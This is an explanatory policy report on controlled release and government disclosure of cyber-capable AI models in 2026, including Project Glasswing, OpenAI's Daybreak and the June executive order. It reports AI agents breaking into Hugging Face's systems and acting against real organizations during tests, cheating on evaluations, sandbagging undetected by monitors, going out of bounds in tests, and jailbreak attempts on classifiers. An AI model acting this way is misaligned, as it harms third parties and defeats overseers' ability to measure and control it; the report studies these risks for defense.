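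A model rated High needs safeguards before release and, if the rating is for cybersecurity, before large-scale internal use as well. A model rated Critical needs them during development. These ratings do not by themselves lead to controlled disclosure, and the developer must decide separately whom to tell and when. The closest measure to briefing defenders that OpenAI lists for a High cyber model is contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefense.

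### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be rated High for cyber capability. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that after several days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, at first limiting its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

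The reported pause before the release had two causes. OpenAI agents running ExploitGym had earlier broken into Hugging Face's systems, in an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run until August 28. Because of the possible Critical rating, internal work on Astra also had to stop if it did not meet new security controls.

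OpenAI continued work that met the controls it introduced in August. Under its 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Whether it followed this rule depends on whether those controls count as such safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way.

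The evidence for the rating was strong but covered only one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" systems. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that began when a hardened browser opened a web page and ended with commands running on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

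*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports mixed results on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, called Elite. The Zero Energy result in December supports the other route to Critical, a complete attack on a hardened target. AISI said its results were consistent with OpenAI's rating.

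### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Anthropic publicly justified restricting Mythos Preview by citing the model's results in the company's own tests. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that it produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from training specifically for it, so a developer has to run cyber tests on every strong new model, including those it never meant for security work.

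Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities were too dangerous for a broad release. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* notes that some observers saw this as posturing before the company's expected IPO. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that policymakers were alarmed, while security professionals thought comparable capabilities had been around for some time.

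Epoch AI's review is the most useful answer to the charge because it separates writing exploits from finding flaws. To measure exploit writing, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so it is fairly clear that there was a jump, but not how large it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many tests.

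The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor vulnerability and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Other AI scanners had already searched curl, so I would not expect any new tool to find much there, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on more neglected software.

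Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgments of severity, both of which save people time in triage.

This makes early access somewhat less valuable than the count of flaws suggests, because defenders could have found some of them with models they already had. Caution is still warranted, because better exploit writing lets attackers finish before the patch ships. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at "50/50", but he also argued in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the right response depends much more on what a model can do and where the trend is heading than on how far it is ahead of the previous one. That seems right for defenders deciding how fast to patch.

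### False alarms, missed alarms and internal use

Acting on a warning has drawbacks even when the warning is correct. OpenAI reported that its new security controls caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. If the warning is false, defenders may have moved staff away from other problems unnecessarily, and they will have less reason to respond to the next warning.

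If the developer misses a dangerous capability, it may release the model to everyone at once, giving defenders no extra time to prepare. The developer can restrict access later, but it can't take back exploits that attackers have already made. That is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did on August 7. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, a short wait if the alternative was launching a Critical model with weaker protections.

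Testing also has to begin before employees use the model widely. Employees' access can be stolen or misused, and a model with strong cyber skills can cause harm without a malicious user, as the Hugging Face breach showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behavioral tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

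The tests need similar precautions. Axios reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations, and AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

One early test is not enough. The unfinished version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Glasswing partners received was well ahead, so a developer that tested only the first would have underestimated the model it was about to release. Cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations, can make a model look more capable than it is. But OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Under OpenAI's framework, any single measurement counts as a lower bound on what a model can do, and work on safeguards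 should start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before the formal decision.

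## Telling governments first

On August 7, 2026, the day OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a White House official confirmed that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Congress had passed no law on advanced AI that would have required this.

A government that receives an early report can do things the developer can't, such as independently checking the developer's claim, warning hospitals and power companies that the developer has never dealt with, and passing the warning to allies. It may also want to use the capability itself, which causes much of the disagreement about telling governments first.

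### From finder to defender

The most detailed design for reporting to governments is a process called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. A group of AI policy researchers proposed it in June 2024, nearly two years before Mythos Preview, after interviewing 66 experts. A "dual-use" capability here is one that could seriously endanger the public but may also help protect it.

The process starts when someone first identifies the capability. This finder could be a member of the developer's staff, an outside tester or a government evaluator. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government, which triages the report and passes it to a working group of defenders led by one agency. For cyber capabilities, that agency would be CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services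 such as power and water. This should all happen before the capability becomes public.

The researchers found four gaps in the US system as it stood in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests did not reliably track dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed about which capabilities counted as dangerous. A test built for one company's model often could not be used on another's.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared that the government would leak their trade secrets. Some finders risked breaking the law just by confirming a result, for example if a model worked out classified nuclear information. Employees had no whistleblower protection, and there was no obvious office to contact.
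- **Coordination.** President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report some test results, but to a bureau of the Commerce Department that was poorly placed to share them widely. The order also relied on a legal power that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defense industry.
- **Defense.** No agency clearly owned newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. Cyber risks were in a better position because CISA already existed.

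To make reports comparable, the proposal called for a standard form and a shared way of ranking urgency. It based the ranking on a scheme that sorts software flaws by what each recipient should do about them. For a cyber capability, the form would need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the version of the model, the tools it had, the token limit and whether its safeguards were on. As AISI's results show, changing any of these can change the test's outcome. Defenders would also need to know what kinds of software the model can attack and who already has access to the model.

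In the proposal's hypothetical cyber case, a leading developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the evaluation, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use. Over the following months, government agencies work with the developer to find flaws in several sectors so that defenders can patch them. A year later, a hostile country with a similar model attacks, but the attack has little effect.

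In the Mythos case, by contrast, CISA, which was supposed to lead the defense, still had no access to Mythos Preview in late April 2026, after the public announcement, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CAISI had access, as did the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the most sensitive US networks. The imagined year of preparation was also optimistic, given how soon GLM-5.3 followed.

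### Which parts exist

The US has made the most progress on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share models before release (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards.

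These agreements are voluntary. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models.

Congress has not enacted the central recommendation, which was to create a coordinator and back it with mandatory reporting. President Trump repealed Biden's order, which contained the earlier reporting requirement. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have a civilian-led federal body oversee the most advanced models. For now, the closest equivalent to the 2024 design is a June 2026 executive order that divides the work among several agencies.

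### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House had considered going further. In early May it was weighing a formal role in vetting all new AI models, though some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed over who should do the testing (Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

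The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the process with other agencies. Models above a certain threshold are "covered frontier models," and the director of the NSA decides which ones qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate."

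The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and work with the government to choose partners for early access. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or approval process.

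Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that the first step isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label might affect how customers or insurers see a model, and the developer may have no way to contest a classified test.

The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. The clearinghouse is supposed to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate who scans which software, check the flaws found, and decide which patches are most urgent. It resembles the 2024 coordinator, but handles individual flaws instead of reports about a model's capabilities. A separate provision directs CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If that works,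 the order could help organizations that developers would probably not have chosen as partners.

Most defenders don't directly gain a head start from the 30 days, because the period comes before partners get the model. If the government had first had Mythos Preview to itself for 30 days, partners would have lost about a quarter of the time they had before GLM-5.3 came out. The delay is worthwhile only if officials use it to find flaws, prepare defenders or choose partners better.

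### A framework that few people have seen

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told The Next Web that it was complete by the deadline. On August 4, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The administration had still not published the framework by October 13, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

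Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would also take part.

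The limit on employee use is helpful because a model can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But it may make companies reluctant to submit a model early, since their own staff would be unable to use it for up to a month.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. In the 2024 design, the warning comes during training, which gives agencies much longer to respond. But waiting makes the test more accurate, since a review of the unfinished Mythos Preview could have wrongly reassured the government. A company can do both by giving a short warning during training and submitting the finished model for a full test, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra.

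The framework leaves out open-weight models. This exclusion avoids restricting American companies that publish their weights, and officials in Washington have little hope of persuading a Chinese lab to submit a model. But the process therefore gives no warning of a release like GLM-5.3. CAISI can test such a model once it is public, but attackers will have it by then too.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

The government influenced releases before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the government's letter as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts.

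OpenAI began working with the administration on its next model, GPT-5.6, before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials previewed GPT-5.6 and asked for a limited launch. On June 26, OpenAI released it to a small group, and the government reportedly had to approve each customer. TechSpot reported that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model."

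The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days later. Twelve days may be enough to test safeguards or warn a few companies, but a defender in Landolt and colleagues' game needs about ten weeks to find and patch a flaw, even with Mythos Preview.

Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had also reviewed Astra. He called the review "a productive process" and said that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it." Neither the government nor OpenAI has said publicly how long officials had the model, what they tested, or whether the review changed anything. OpenAI's September 1 account of the preparations for release did not mention the review.

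It is also hard to know who else takes part. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, declined to name the participating companies but said the agency was talking extensively with leading developers.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which covers internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After a follow-up meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik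 that quotes the White House statement. Auditors could check whether a developer tests its models properly and reports what it finds, but a coordinator would still have to send the warning to defenders.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The US order is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Under Article 52 of the act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can therefore give notice before release, but the notice mainly identifies the model as belonging to a regulated class. A developer could send it long before discovering that the model can write exploits. The act separately requires developers to report serious incidents,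 but that duty applies only after an incident has occurred.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, also covers more than incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but a worrying result on a cyber test does not by itself count as one. Large developers must also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A capability like that of Mythos Preview could appear in such a summary before release, but the summary could arrive after the developer had already given the model to partners, so it is a poor substitute for an immediate warning.

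### Should a spy agency go first?

The strongest reason for caution about the US process is that the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds zero-days is useful for both, and each flaw the agency keeps for its own operations remains open in everyone else's software. The NSA got Mythos Preview before CISA did, and in August Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models."

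There are good arguments for including the NSA anyway. It knows how skilled attackers work, and it can judge whether a model would succeed against a well-defended target, which public benchmarks measure poorly. Refusing the NSA early access would also achieve little in the long run if the agency could use the model after release. The US government already has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software maker or keep it for intelligence work.

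The June order does not mention that procedure. It does allow access agreements to limit how the government uses a model, so a developer could ask officials to report every flaw they find during the review. Such a requirement would answer much of the objection, at least for flaws, but only people inside the process know whether any agreement includes one. Sending the flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse by default would be safer than relying on each developer to negotiate.

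Another way to reduce the danger is to give CISA and CAISI access at the same time as the NSA. Outsiders could also use CAISI's public findings to compare models. But the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are right, defenders outside the process would have to rely more on the developers' own claims.

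### Favoring some companies

The government also helps choose which companies get early access, which may give them a commercial advantage as well as a security one. Smaller AI developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a president could reward allies or punish critics by deciding who gets a model and when. It cites the administration's long dispute with Anthropic, including the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

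The case for "de facto licensing" is fairly convincing. The order rules out mandatory approval, but a company that had just watched the government restrict a competitor's models would find it hard to refuse a request. The case for deliberate favoritism is weaker, since the administration also made OpenAI delay its launch.

If the developer alone makes the choice, it may favor its best customers or investors, and it knows less than the government about which water utility or regional bank would cause the most damage if it failed. The developer and the government could choose better together than either would alone. The center accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly supported a government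 power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favoritism.

Secrecy makes these safeguards difficult to apply. The government has a good reason to classify the tests, because developers could otherwise train for them and attackers could learn what it considers hard to defend. The reason for keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret is much less clear. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official defended the secrecy by saying the government doesn't have to share everything that is unclassified. But a company can't show that the government treated it unfairly if it has never seen the rules.

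### What happens to other countries?

The software that American models can attack is used worldwide, but the order gives no foreign government a right to a warning. Officials have not made clear whether allies can be trusted partners or whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. The June export controls increased these doubts. Brookings reported that the directive required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that it strengthened calls abroad for countries to build their own AI systems.

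The UK has done better than most countries. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the June directive did not keep Mythos 5 from it for long. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and AISI, and describes working with them to test its safeguards and look for security flaws in its products. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before announcing them, and American officials briefed Britain's cyber agency.

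Most countries have no comparable institute or relationship. They still benefit when a software maker fixes a flaw, since the patch is usually available everywhere. They benefit less from briefings that reach only American agencies and companies, because their own hospitals and banks get no early warning to install patches faster. The 2024 proposal suggested passing relevant warnings to close intelligence allies or, for some risks, to wider international groups. Telling each additional government increases the chance that the information will leak or that another spy agency will use it. A general warning to patch faster is much less risky to share than a list of flaws or access to the model, so governments could share it far more widely.

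## Giving selected defenders early access to the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced early access to Mythos Preview for selected companies so that they could search their own code for flaws while attackers still had weaker tools. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials at the time.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Seven are large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two are security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of the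 code that attackers can target. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than the public dates suggest.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model credits, which would average about $2 million per organization. After using these, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits were for Anthropic's own service, so they probably cost the company much less than $100 million. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to help open-source maintainers cope with the extra work. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security efforts, received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

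The model was for defensive work only. Anthropic expected partners to search their own code and the open-source code they depend on, probe finished programs without looking at the source, and run penetration tests, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weak points. Penetration testing needs a model that will carry out an attack when asked, so Anthropic had to protect the program by choosing its partners well rather than just training the model to refuse.

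The original agreements also required confidentiality. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners kept their findings within the program and reported them to Anthropic, not to other defenders. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners had asked for this protection. That is easy to believe, since no software maker wants others discussing a flaw in its product before the patch is out. But the same rule can stop a partner that finds a flaw in a shared component from warning the other companies that use it.

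In May, Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share information with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed the usual disclosure norms, such as allowing time for a patch. ITPro pointed out that Anthropic also no longer had to handle every exchange, which could have made it a bottleneck.

### What the partners found

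On May 22, Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the total at more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Mozilla, described in the report as an outside tester, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

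The Mozilla figure is the most reliable of these because it counts flaws that a named maker fixed in a named release. The figure of ten thousand counts flaws found, and nobody outside the program can check it. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German AI news site KIberblick, explains that Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, but the list omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches. The severity ratings are also uncertain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) showed that Claude rated flaws on the public list as high or critical far more often than the maintainers did. If partners relied on the model's ratings, their total is probably too high as well.

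The tenfold increases don't show how much was due to the model and how much to extra effort. A company with free credits and a new program to staff will search harder than it did the year before, whichever model it uses.

By October the reported numbers were much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code itself. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical, which is close to Cloudflare's one in five. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners had answered its survey. That estimate would be right only if the other partners had also found a great many flaws, but those with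 the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

A later result from Firefox shows the limits of one round of early access. Firefox had just been through one of the most thorough AI searches on record when OpenAI reported in November that a newer, stronger model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. Some may have been in code written since the spring. Even so, defenders will probably need another head start with each big jump in capability.

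### The June expansion

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced access for about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new group filled gaps in the first by adding organizations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many of them were vendors whose code other organizations rely on.

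Anthropic also explained more clearly than it had in April how it chose partners. It selected organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet security requirements before it received the model.

Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first serious open-weight rival, GLM-5.3, arrived about two months later. The expansion was therefore more urgent than Anthropic had thought, and the defenders it added had much less time than the launch partners to use the model before attackers had something close to it.

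### Sixty-three days

A week after the expansion, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners could now use in place of Mythos Preview at less than half the price. The two differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask for. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch some harmless requests. They were triggered, for any reason, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

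The release came 63 days after the launch of Glasswing. In the game that Landolt and colleagues built, the best window is 168 days with two flaws and 84 days with one, so Anthropic's window was shorter than both. It was also slightly shorter than the time one patch takes in the game. So if Anthropic had given everyone the unrestricted model on June 9, attackers would often have had it before the first patches were out.

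But attackers using Fable 5 still had less than the partners. Someone who asks it for an exploit gets the older model, so in the game's terms the attacker is still a generation behind. The window for cyber work therefore stayed open for as long as the classifiers worked. They did well in early tests. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, though AISI made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch attackers first. This is weaker protection than keeping the model from the public, but it preserved part of the head start and let everyone else use the model for other work.

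On June 12, the US export controls cut off access to both models. Attackers lost a possible tool, but the defenders who were supposed to be ahead of them also lost Mythos 5. The developer described by Landolt and colleagues tries to avoid this outcome. By August 21, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again.

The release of Fable 5 ended the first window in the sense that the public could now use a model of the same class. The release of GLM-5.3, about 17 weeks after the launch of Glasswing, probably mattered more to attackers, because nobody can force people who run the weights themselves to use a classifier.

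### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI announced its own program, Daybreak, in May. Anthropic had started by picking organizations and keeping the model from everyone else. OpenAI mostly releases its general models widely, with safeguards, and then lifts some of them for people who pass its checks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two access tiers the company introduced on August 10. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system that screens cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants for either tier must prove their identity, make legal statements about how they will use the models, and accept monitoring. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a device that makes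 it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

The tiers differ widely in how often they carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent in Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Blue turns off the outside screening but keeps the refusals the model learned in training. These refusals protect against misuse but also hinder defenders' work, because confirming that a flaw is serious often means building an exploit for it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

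The selected organizations had very little time with GPT-6 Astra before its wider release in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Daybreak organizations would get the model first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days." Only a few trusted testers had the strongest cyber functions, so nearly all of the head start depended on what the public version would refuse to do.

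On November 5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorized searches for vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 flaws in Firefox. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that it went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow over the following weeks. By default, requests through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to use the model that way.

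Besides misuse, OpenAI worried that a model with few safeguards might attack a system that its user never meant to touch, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. To test for this, OpenAI gave its models a difficult task and surrounded it with off-limits services that were deliberately easy to break into. GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. The rate in ordinary work may be lower, because the test makes going out of bounds unusually easy. Still, OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved defenders since August.

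Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On October 6, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers that security teams can apply for, and existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier. The table compares the two companies' programs. The admission rules for Anthropic's tiers come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits on access |
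|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 users, with background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 users, on managed devices |
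| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | Identity checks and monitoring |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber began with selected customers |

Anthropic's lowest tier is also quite restrictive. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 simulated attack tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. At both companies, most approved defenders therefore get a model that will analyze flaws but rarely attack anything. Checks matter most for the Red tiers, where a dishonest or careless user would have almost the full capability.

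### How many to admit

Each added partner can protect more software but could also leak access to the model or a list of unfixed flaws. Suppose each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of causing such a leak. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40 percent with 50 partners and about 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is only for illustration, but the risk grows in much the same way at other small values.

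The benefit grows more slowly with each added partner if the developer admits the most important organizations first. The early partners protect everyone who installs their patches, while later ones may protect little beyond their own networks. At some point, another partner adds more risk than protection. The developer can admit more partners before reaching that point as rivals catch up, because a leak does less damage when attackers will soon get a similar model anyway. That is a good reason to start with a small group and expand it quickly, as Anthropic did.

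The number of people with access matters too, since one large bank may have more security staff than ten small software makers. Anthropic limits this number with caps of 75 and 25 users. Its Red Team applicants must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Keeping the group small does not guarantee secrecy, and people outside the program gained unauthorized access to Mythos.

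Developers can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a user can keep steering the model toward something harmful. Since August, business customers have had access to Mythos 5 through a scanning product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but takes no other instructions. Security firms are building similar tools for their own customers, and OpenAI allows companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco to do the same with its cyber models.

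The scanner seems the most promising way to reach small organizations, which could benefit without employing anyone who knows how to direct such a model. Anthropic intends it for code that customers own, but a customer could copy open-source code, scan it, and get a list of unfixed flaws to exploit as zero-days. The company running the scanner would need to notice when a customer was searching somebody else's program.

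Some form of selective access is hard to avoid. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer can vet that many as carefully as the first 50, and among so many members, someone would almost certainly misuse their access or lose control of it.

### Large American firms first

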